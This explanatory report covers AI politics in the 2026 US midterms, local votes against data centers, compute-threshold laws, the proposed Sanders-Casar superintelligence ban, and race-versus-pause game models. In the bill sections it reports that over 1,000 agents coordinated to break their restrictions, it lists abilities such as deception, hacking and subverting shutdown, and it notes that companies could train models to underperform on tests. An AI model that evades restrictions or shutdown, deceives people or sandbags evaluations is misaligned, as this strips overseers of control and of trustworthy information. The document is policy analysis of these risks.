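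Other polls support Hashim. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll, less than half a percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

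The figures differ so much because one question let voters call several issues major factors, while the other let them name only one as the most important. The exit poll may also have mainly measured views on the data centers themselves. Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe its question as being about "AI data centers". A voter worried about an electricity bill could truthfully call data centers a major factor without having any opinion about how companies train AI.

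An issue can also be a major factor in people's votes without changing them. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. People who opposed data centers mostly voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

Just before the election, commentators who doubted the issue's importance cited an NBC News poll in which only 3 percent of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason replies that nobody would have named them in 2024, and that anger about data centers adds to anger about the cost of living, the issue voters in that poll named most often. This is plausible, but if voters were already going to punish the president's party for high prices, data centers may have given them one more complaint without giving Democrats many more votes.

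According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers. Candidates who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try the issue. Neither explanation does much to show whether data centers won the election, but the weaker results make that claim harder to support.

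Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of voters can still decide an election if they feel strongly enough. Gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet single-issue voters on both can swing elections. If half a percent of all voters switched between two candidates over AI, the margin between them would move by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close race, but nobody has shown that this many voters did.

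Politicians may have changed their positions on data centers more than voters did. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Politicians who worry that an issue might lose them an election can change their positions before anyone knows whether it would. Campaigners who want a constituency for limits on AI hope for this kind of reaction.

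### Forty of forty-one

Local voters had a much clearer choice, and they sided against data centers on 40 of 41 ballot measures. Mills explains that they approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement. It would have applied to other developments as well, so the result was not clearly a vote for data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC as describing all 41 measures as restrictions on construction, which is wrong for the 13 that supported it.

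Published counts differ slightly. Reason reported the day after the election that the industry had won two of the 41. Another count has the industry losing 46 of 47, which adds six measures that all went against data centers. That count may include votes from earlier in 2026, which Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists separately from those on 3 November. The industry lost at least 95 percent of the measures in each of these counts.

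Some measures ban data centers, while others limit their size, change the zoning of a particular site or require voters to approve each project. A few are only advisory. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data-center companies that want tax breaks.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The state already has more than 200 data centers. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of its residents favored a temporary ban on new ones. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua voted for outright bans. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

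The dispute also reached Ohio's Senate race, where the Democratic candidate, Sherrod Brown, made data centers central to his campaign and called Husted "the face of data centers". Brown won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate. Ohio's local opponents of data centers now have an ally in Washington as well as bans in their own towns. But a ban in Piqua doesn't apply in the next town, and the bans on new sites leave the state's existing data centers in place.

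### Whether the votes slow training

A limit of 25 megawatts would not stop a small company from training a model. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and performs 10^15 operations a second, a 25-megawatt site could run 12,500 chips and complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about nine days. But the largest new AI sites draw a gigawatt or more, at least forty times the limit. The measures in Conneaut and the other three towns therefore exclude the sites that frontier developers want most, although the voters probably did not intend to limit AI training.

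Forty towns are too few to slow the industry on their own, because a developer can build somewhere else. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, pointed out in Mills's article that parts of the country still want the investment. The Information reports that Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, is responding to the backlash by converting old telephone buildings. Elon Musk said after the election that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

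State governments could have a larger effect. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data-center capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell that week on fears of slower construction.

Goldman's 45 percent is an estimate of the share of construction that moratoria might affect, and some of those projects might only start six months late or move to another state. Even if moratoria blocked all of them, the industry would still grow. A company that had planned to double its computing power in a year and lost 45 percent of the addition would still have 55 percent more than before. It could also protect its training runs by giving them chips that would otherwise have served customers.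 A shortage might therefore lead first to higher prices or slower products, and affect frontier training only if the moratoria lasted.

Training runs that move to another country would be just as dangerous, but harder for American officials to inspect. If someone tracks the projects that towns turned away, it will become clearer over the next year or two whether local bans mainly delay projects or relocate them.

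### Electricity bills and dangerous models

Most people who voted against data centers probably weren't trying to prevent the loss of human control over AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years.

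Governments could address these complaints without slowing AI. The Trump administration reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centers, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Some business-friendly Democrats prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a town benefits in return for permission to build. If such agreements satisfied residents, construction could speed up.

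However, evidence suggests a wider unease. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, takes the complaints about electricity and water seriously but thinks that anxiety about AI also affects how people see data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless". When he explained that they helped to run Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that both already worked well enough and asked why more should be built, an objection that cheaper electricity would not address.

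A few successful candidates also ran on AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to regulate AI. He also linked AI to jobs and the cost of living, so his victory doesn't show how many people voted for him because of the ban. In Montana, an advertisement featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

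People who fear that AI could cause human extinction can vote with people who dislike the noise of cooling fans to stop the same data center. They are less likely to agree on a limit on training, which would do nothing about a data center that runs chatbots near someone's home. The local votes are good evidence that Americans will refuse the AI industry something it badly wants, but much weaker evidence that they would support a cap on training compute.

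### Whether AI will become a party issue

Critics of a mass movement worried that AI would become a partisan fight, and there were signs of this in November. A Hart Research poll found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which has an interest in persuading Democrats to use the issue, commissioned the poll. Earlier surveys had also found concern rising among liberals but not among conservatives. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, so the safety groups will have fewer Republican allies.

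Even with large majorities, the Democrats could not pass most bills alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim expected the Democrats to have at most 56, so they would need at least four Republicans as well as President Trump's signature. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Irwin and colleagues report that progressives want moratoria, moderates want to slow AI without banning it, and others would start with children's safety or disclosure rules. One party insider told them that there is no plan.

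But ordinary Republicans have not started defending the industry. Persily said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in their votes in places that restricted data centers. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Each party can still accuse the other of being too close to technology companies.

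Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* argued before the vote that how the parties polarized over AI would depend on unpredictable events and on how politicians exploited them. In Sweden, the opposition attacked the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, after he admitted using AI for second opinions on policy. Something similar could happen in America after an AI accident, and each party's position could depend on whom it could blame.

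### Anthropic's $40 million

Opponents of regulation can easily answer talk of a popular revolt by pointing out that the best-funded part of the electoral campaign for AI safety has close ties to a frontier developer. Anthropic gave two donations of $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, and its chief executive gave the network another $1 million.

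Anthropic stipulated that its donations must not go to elections, according to Sledge, so the $40 million did not directly pay for Public First's support of Bores or anyone else. But the restriction does not make the network independent of Anthropic, because a nonprofit that has $40 million for other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for campaigns.

A company may also want regulation because it expects to cope with the rules better than its competitors. Leading the Future argues that regulation entrenches established companies. Its own money comes from OpenAI's president and AI investors, so people who profit from AI paid for both sides of the contest, and a voter who distrusts the whole industry could reasonably ignore both.

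The charge is weaker against the rest of the opposition. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI employees but also from teachers' and professors' unions. PauseAI and the other protest groups are separate organizations with much smaller budgets. The votes on data centers are the hardest to dismiss as artificial, because Anthropic needs new data centers as much as its rivals do and so would have little reason to encourage bans.

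Anthropic's support probably influences what Public First asks for more than whether Americans are worried. The network wants binding safety rules for frontier developers, which Anthropic can accept. Amodei opposes a general pause, and a network that depends on his company and its staff would risk losing their support if it campaigned for one. People who want a legal halt to frontier training will therefore have to find most of their money elsewhere.

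## What laws and bills that limit training say

Towns can refuse a data center, but stopping a training run against a company's will takes a law. No law in force in the United States or the European Union sets a maximum size for training runs. Existing laws require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. Several bills would go further. Two progressive members of Congress introduced the strictest one in September 2026. Its title mentions superintelligence, but the bill would forbid much more than that.

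### How a compute threshold works

A law on frontier models has to distinguish them from the simpler software that helps banks and employers make decisions, as a California State Assembly committee analysis also does. Most lawmakers draw the line by training compute because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

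The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for every token of training data, a token being a word or part of a word. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the total is:

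6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This total is just above California's legal threshold of 10^26. With half as much data, it would be 6 × 10^25, below California's threshold but well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Inspectors could check a company's figure against its hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 percent of full speed, they need about 35 days for this training run. A company that reported a run of that size but kept the chips busy for four months would need to explain the extra time.

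Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all the parameters makes the estimate too high. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs only 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Later stages of training also add to the total. California's law explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold months after pretraining ends.

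At $2 an hour per chip and the same speed, a training run at the lower threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one at the higher threshold of 10^26 costs about $140 million. Many startups could afford the smaller run. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, had counted more than 30 models above the lower threshold.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

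| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
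| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Much the same as California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws caps training. The European duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU's plan to delay parts of the AI Act mainly affected other rules, such as those on hiring software. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the EU has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The Commission can also have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but the act largely doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

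Developers can show they comply with the EU's rules by following a code of practice, which experts finished in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest the three laws come to slowing or stopping training, but each company chooses its own criteria, as with the promises made in Seoul in 2024.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally. A plan could satisfy the law without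 ever requiring the company to stop training.

The fines are also small compared with what companies gain by racing. In Grace's arms-race game, a penalty changes a company's behavior only if it exceeds the benefit of racing. A fine of $1 million would be negligible for a company that has reportedly signed computing deals worth hundreds of billions. Such a fine may still be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing costs little and breaking the law would embarrass the company.

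Experts influenced these laws more than public pressure did. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew heavily on their report. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed that ban. In both states, the legislature passed a stronger bill than the governor would accept.

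### What Washington has done without Congress

In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked frontier developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let the company restore them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

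An October 2026 analysis by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can't plan around secret standards, and the public can't tell whether officials are applying them to dangerous models or to companies the president dislikes.

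These actions restricted access to finished models but left companies free to train new ones. They show that the federal government can remove a frontier model from the market within days. Campaigners who want a legal limit can now cite a real example of such intervention, but they didn't cause it, and it lasted less than three weeks.

### Bills that would require testing

Congress has passed very little on AI. A June tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists one law, the Take It Down Act, which gives websites 48 hours to remove sexual images published without consent. In a speech in the Congressional Record, Sanders complained that Congress had not passed any significant law on the effects of AI.

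The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the most substantial bipartisan testing bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy program to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and disclose internal materials such as their code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that government testers would try to break each model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers do, and that the program would study options for extreme cases, including nationalization.

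A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million a year, a far heavier penalty than California's. But the bill requires developers only to take part in the tests, so it would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that the department found could help someone build a weapon. The ban applies to deployment in commerce, so a company could probably train a model and use it internally without breaking the law.

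This bill would still give Congress evidence that it now lacks, from testers the companies do not choose or pay. Legislators could later use that evidence to justify a limit. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, put a program with the same name into a much broader AI proposal, according to her office's summary, so the idea appeals to more than one kind of conservative.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced another, less restrictive bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines on using AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary, so a company could ignore them and continue training as before.

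### The moratorium on data centers

The data-center bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would restrict the supply of computing power rather than any particular model. It would stop both new projects and construction already under way. Its 20-megawatt threshold applies only to sites that the bill defines by their equipment. The bill would also cover sites of any size that develop or run AI "at scale", but it does not define that term.

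The moratorium would last until a later law explicitly ended it and guaranteed, among other things, that new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they create union jobs. Congress could still repeal the whole act at any time, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The strict conditions therefore mainly give supporters of the moratorium a list of demands to bargain over.

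Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that the bill's sponsors want to allow time for strong federal rules. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, predicts slower internet services and the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs. The coalition has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, but some damage to ordinary services is likely because the same buildings often run both AI and other software.

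Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine or prison sentence for building illegally. The export ban would stop nearly all shipments of AI hardware abroad, to American allies as well as China, because no country seems to have laws comparable to the ones the bill demands. This partly answers the complaint that a moratorium would help foreign rivals, although China also makes its own chips.

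### Amodei's outline and the British bill

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

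Amodei's plan would allow training unless the government objects. Pause campaigners want training to be illegal until the developer shows that it is safe. The difference would matter most when the evidence is unclear, which it usually will be before a model exists. If an overworked or timid agency failed to act, as the Swiss regulator did with Credit Suisse, training would continue under Amodei's plan but stop under a ban.

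The British Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and abroad. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, so the group's briefings of lawmakers have produced a bill. But Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill rather than a government bill, and private members' bills seldom get enough parliamentary time to become law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban could affect one of the leading developers directly.

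### What the superintelligence bill would forbid

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill combines three restrictions:

- a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence
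- a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic"
- a temporary pause on developing advanced AI, which means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that a system counts as superintelligence if it outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had narrowed this definition since their first announcement. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording might have outlawed a model OpenAI released the same day, which the company's president said could qualify as artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that equals humans.

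The precursor ban would affect more systems. Del Schlangen writes in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. The bill's announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would cover systems that can subvert commands to shut down.

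The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one such characteristic, including inside a company. It would therefore cover unreleased systems, unlike laws that apply only when a developer releases a model to the public.

The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

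People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution.

### How the bill would apply to a current model

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, may not count as superintelligence. It is better than most people at programming and mathematics, but whether it outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks would depend on which tasks a court counted and which humans it compared the model with. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove that the model could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity.

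They would have a much easier case under the precursor ban. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research. A court could question whether doubling the rate of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Schlangen points out, a model that automates research would qualify regardless of how "greatly" is read. Fable would also be open to challenge over deception, since nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

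If the court agreed, Anthropic could not sell the model, use it internally or even keep it. The same would apply to a hobbyist who had downloaded a capable Chinese model, because the ban covers possession. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to remove them from a model instead of deleting it. But the skills that help with AI research are mostly ordinary programming skills, and without them Fable would not be much use to the software companies that pay for it.

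The pause would apply separately. Anthropic does not publish Fable's training compute, but a 2026 frontier model has almost certainly used more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic would have to stop developing the model and its planned successor until the department was ready. It would then need a charter, a development plan and approval for public release, and its next model would still be illegal if it had a precursor characteristic.

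### Whether the definitions are too broad

Schlangen is right that the bill would cover existing systems. Its sponsors nearly said so in their September press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill's title is therefore misleading, because it refers to superintelligence while the bill would come close to stopping the development of powerful AI. In polls, about twice as many Americans wanted to hold back superintelligence until it is safe as wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI.

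Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive, because the law already forbids people to keep nerve gas or build a bomb at home, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Some of the listed abilities have also caused harm. According to the sponsors' announcement, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents coordinated in July to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

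Vagueness is a more serious problem because the bill carries prison sentences. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. The bill's phrase "could lead to" might cover almost any improvement in reasoning or memory. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and a developer can't be sure which abilities a model will have until after training. An engineer who trained any large model might therefore be taking that risk.

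Congress could fix much of this by replacing the general descriptions with tests. For example, a model might be illegal only if it completed a stated share of AI research tasks without help, or if it broke into a set of protected computers during an official evaluation. The new department could update the tests, and existing models that stayed under the limits could remain on sale. Companies would know where the limits were, but they would have an incentive to train models to do badly on the tests.

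Some people who want strong regulation also declined to support the bill. Marcus, who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country. He wrote before the bill's text appeared, but his objection still applies because later changes left the ban permanent and the treaties only a goal. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

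Other supporters work at companies the bill would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, called catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some insiders think the danger justifies a drastic law, though it isn't evidence that the bill's definitions would work in court.

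### What a ban would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, called the ban "a profound mistake". It argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied to this kind of objection by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

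Some of the best-known medical AI is evidence for Casar's position. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, took thousands of times less computing power to train than the bill's threshold. Hospital software that reads scans would usually be far below the threshold too. But many scientists now use general-purpose models every day to write code and analyze results, and the precursor ban could take those models away immediately. ITIF's objection is therefore stronger against the ban than against the pause.

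The burden of the pause depends on its length, which would be hard to predict. Few government departments are ever fully staffed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau did not open for a year, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. A president who wanted the pause to continue could delay appointments, while one who disliked it could fill the department quickly and issue weak rules. Legislators could reduce both risks by setting a deadline for the rules and stating what they must contain.

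People who think the chance of catastrophe is high would accept a pause of several years, as Marcus might. ITIF's statement lists benefits but doesn't estimate that chance, so it doesn't show whether the pause would be worthwhile. The sponsors likewise say little about what patients and workers would lose.

### Whether the rules would protect the biggest companies

Opponents also argue that regulation favors established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Supporters of the Sanders bill object instead to self-regulation. Sanders says Congress can't let a few chief executives write their own rules, and Casar says voluntary promises based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

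The texts differ in whom they would help. California's revenue limit exempts small companies from most of its duties. The superintelligence bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a startup spending about $14 million on a training run, which would need the same kind of charter as Google. But the bill would hurt the leading companies most because it could outlaw their best products, so they would be unlikely to write such a law for themselves.

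The data-center moratorium would be less of a burden on companies that already own large sites. They could continue to train and sell models, while newcomers could not build sites. Existing computing power would become scarcer and more valuable. A pause that allowed current models to stay on the market would similarly favor the companies selling them, since nobody could train a better competitor.

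Amodei's waiting period would probably help companies that are slightly behind, because the leader would have to wait first. This would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, at least when it was ahead. But the government's power to block training could easily favor companies with good lobbyists, especially if officials made decisions in secret, as they do now. Publishing the evidence and reasons for each decision, with security details removed, would make favoritism easier to detect.

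### What could pass in 2027

Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Democrats will control both houses but will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Senate will have at most 56 Democrats, so at least 11 Republicans would have to vote to override.

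The superintelligence bill has almost no chance in its present form. Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors as the election approached. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He seems very unlikely to sign a law that would ban superintelligence and create a new department to enforce the ban.

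In a November interview, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would stop recursive self-improvement until people had better control over it. He thought some Republicans might support the bill. The superintelligence bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, so he would need new wording. A law could forbid companies to let their newest models work on successors without approval. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the same activity for a shorter time, so limits on this activity are the most promising basis for a compromise between progressives and at least one frontier company.

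A testing law modeled on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be easier to pass. It has supporters in both parties, applies to few companies and would let training continue. Congress could attach it to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defense authorization, so that he couldn't veto one without vetoing the other. Measures on narrower harms have even better prospects, but they wouldn't slow frontier training. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* judged the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict AI copies of people's voices and faces, viable because six of its 11 cosponsors were Republicans.

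Trump's actions in June suggest that he objects less to controlling AI companies than to losing his freedom to decide how. He might accept a law that let his administration block a dangerous training run but did not require it to. Such a law would be valuable after a serious accident or under a different president. Until then, it might do little except give the government another way to pressure companies.

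Federal legislation could leave fewer limits than there are now. The industry wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, and Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats might be able to get federal testing in exchange for accepting preemption. If the federal rules were weaker than California's, the deal would leave frontier developers with fewer duties than they have now. Campaigners could ask Congress to let states keep any stricter rules, but the companies would then have much less reason to support the deal.

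The new majority's committees don't need the president's approval to subpoena documents or question executives under oath about why they trained a model, what their safety staff advised and what happened when an agent escaped. The answers could help legislators write better definitions than the ones in the superintelligence bill, and could show whether the voluntary framework has ever led the government to delay a model.

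## Models of what a limit on training would do

No country has limited AI training, and Congress is unlikely to do so in 2027, so researchers have to rely on simplified models of how rival countries and developers would respond to a limit. The results depend mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be, how fast training gets cheaper, and whether China would accept the same limit.

### When a country gains by pausing

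Roussel and colleagues model two countries trying to build superintelligence. Each chooses to race or to pause. A country that pauses prioritizes safety but can still finish first, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. If a country that raced finishes first, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and both countries suffer. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

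A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version of the game, the loser gets nothing even if all goes well. A catastrophe costs each country C, so C = 5 means that it is five times as bad as a safe win is good. When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of the lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing while its rival pauses multiplies a country's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). With σ at 0.1, one of the values in the paper, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, which turns an even chance of winning into an 82 percent chance. The table shows one country's average result when neither is ahead.

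| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| This country races | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

If C is below about 1.6, each country races whatever the other does. If C is between about 1.6 and 9, each does best by copying the other, as in the more dangerous version of Grace's two-company game. If C is above about 9, each pauses even if the other races.

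These results change when one country has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time, both countries race only when C is below about 1.4. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Above 3.6, both pause. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, also makes pausing more attractive.

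Many people would consider human extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so self-interest does not always favor racing. But a government may not believe that the risk is 15 percent. If the risk is 5 percent and neither country is ahead, racing is always better until extinction is about 2.9 times as bad as winning is good. Oddly, the lower risk also reduces the ratio above which each country would pause regardless of its rival, from 9 to 5.2. This happens because the model uses the same number for the danger of racing and for the speed it adds, although a reckless shortcut might save very little time.

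The model's treatment of pausing is also optimistic, since nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence with no risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. They think governments are becoming more worried, and mention the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. Governments gave up little by taking these steps, so the steps are weak evidence that any government would give up a lead.

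### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes the view that countries developing AI face a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, the first country with AI as capable as the best humans in every field would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. In a model with two countries, each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did.

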